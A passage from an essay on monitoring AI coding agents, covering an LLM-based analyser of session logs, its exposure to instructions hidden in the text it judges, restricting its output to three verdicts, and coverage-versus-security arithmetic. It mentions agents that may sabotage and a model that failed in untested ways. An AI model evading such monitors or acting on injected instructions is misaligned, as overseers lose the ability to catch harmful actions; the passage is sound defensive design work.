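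### A language model as the analyser

The analyser is different because it has to interpret what an agent is doing. A command that deletes a thousand files might be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on the task, and a fixed rule that recognises the command can't determine its purpose. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the solution OpenAI was using in March 2026. After each session, a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the tool use and written reasoning of the company's coding agents and passed suspicious cases to people.

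Lines of code are a poor measure of the risk in such an analyser, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, which no reviewer can check one at a time. A model a tenth of the size would be just as hard to review and would probably miss more. Formal proof, as used for seL4, doesn't solve this either, because nobody has a formal specification of "suspicious".

Companies can test the analyser instead, but tests support a much weaker conclusion. If the analyser detects all of *n* randomly chosen harmful sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 successes, the limit is 0.1%. This applies only to sessions like those in the test, and a new kind of agent may behave differently.

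The analyser also shares a weakness with Log4j, which treated part of a logged message as an instruction. A language model has no fully reliable way to separate the text it should judge from instructions inside that text.

For this kind of system, "minimal" has to describe what the analyser can do. It needs a copy of the records, but it doesn't need tools, passwords or an internet connection. Its output can be limited to three verdicts: clear, unsure or alarm. A choice among three carries less than two bits of information, so even a completely compromised analyser could do little except give the wrong verdict. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the output is one of the three and treat anything else as an alarm. The analyser should also be unable to cancel an alarm raised by a fixed rule.

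These limits make the analyser less helpful to the people who handle its alarms, who would like an explanation. An explanation has to be free text, so it may repeat whatever the agent wrote. A company can allow explanations if it displays them as plain text and no other program acts on them. The graphics driver and serving software that run the model are still large, which is a good reason to put the analyser on a machine that holds nothing else of value.

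### What a simpler monitor misses

A monitor made only of fixed rules would be much easier to secure, but it would miss any harmful behaviour that its developers had not listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that laboratory tests can't reveal every way a model may fail, and describes using reasoning models to find new failures from users' responses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action before restoring limited use.

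Wider coverage takes a lot of computing power and is hard to achieve. The newsletter thezvi quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

A rough calculation suggests that coverage usually matters more than the monitor's own security, as long as a compromised monitor can do no other harm. Suppose a complex monitor catches 90% of harmful actions while it works, but has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control. It catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% overall. A simple monitor that catches 60% while it works and has a 1% chance of compromise catches about 59% overall. The complex monitor remains better until its chance of compromise exceeds 34%.

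If the monitor has privileges, a company would also have to weigh the damage it could cause against the extra harmful actions a complex monitor catches. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed the computers its sensor was supposed to protect, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM stole keys that had nothing to do with monitoring.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the privileged part simple and doing the complicated work elsewhere. The collector on the host would record everything without interpreting it, so it would rarely need to change. The analyser would run on its own machine, so it could change every week without putting the host at risk. Recording everything produces a manageable amount of extra data. A thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, produce about 17 gigabytes of text a day. Even if their tools return ten times as much, a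 day's total fits on an ordinary disk.

The disadvantage is delay. An analyser on another machine may not finish until after the agent has acted, and one that runs after the session ends will always be too late to stop the action. For actions that do damage within seconds, such as deleting a database, the company still needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the analyser. It can withhold permission to delete the database, or require a person to approve the command first.
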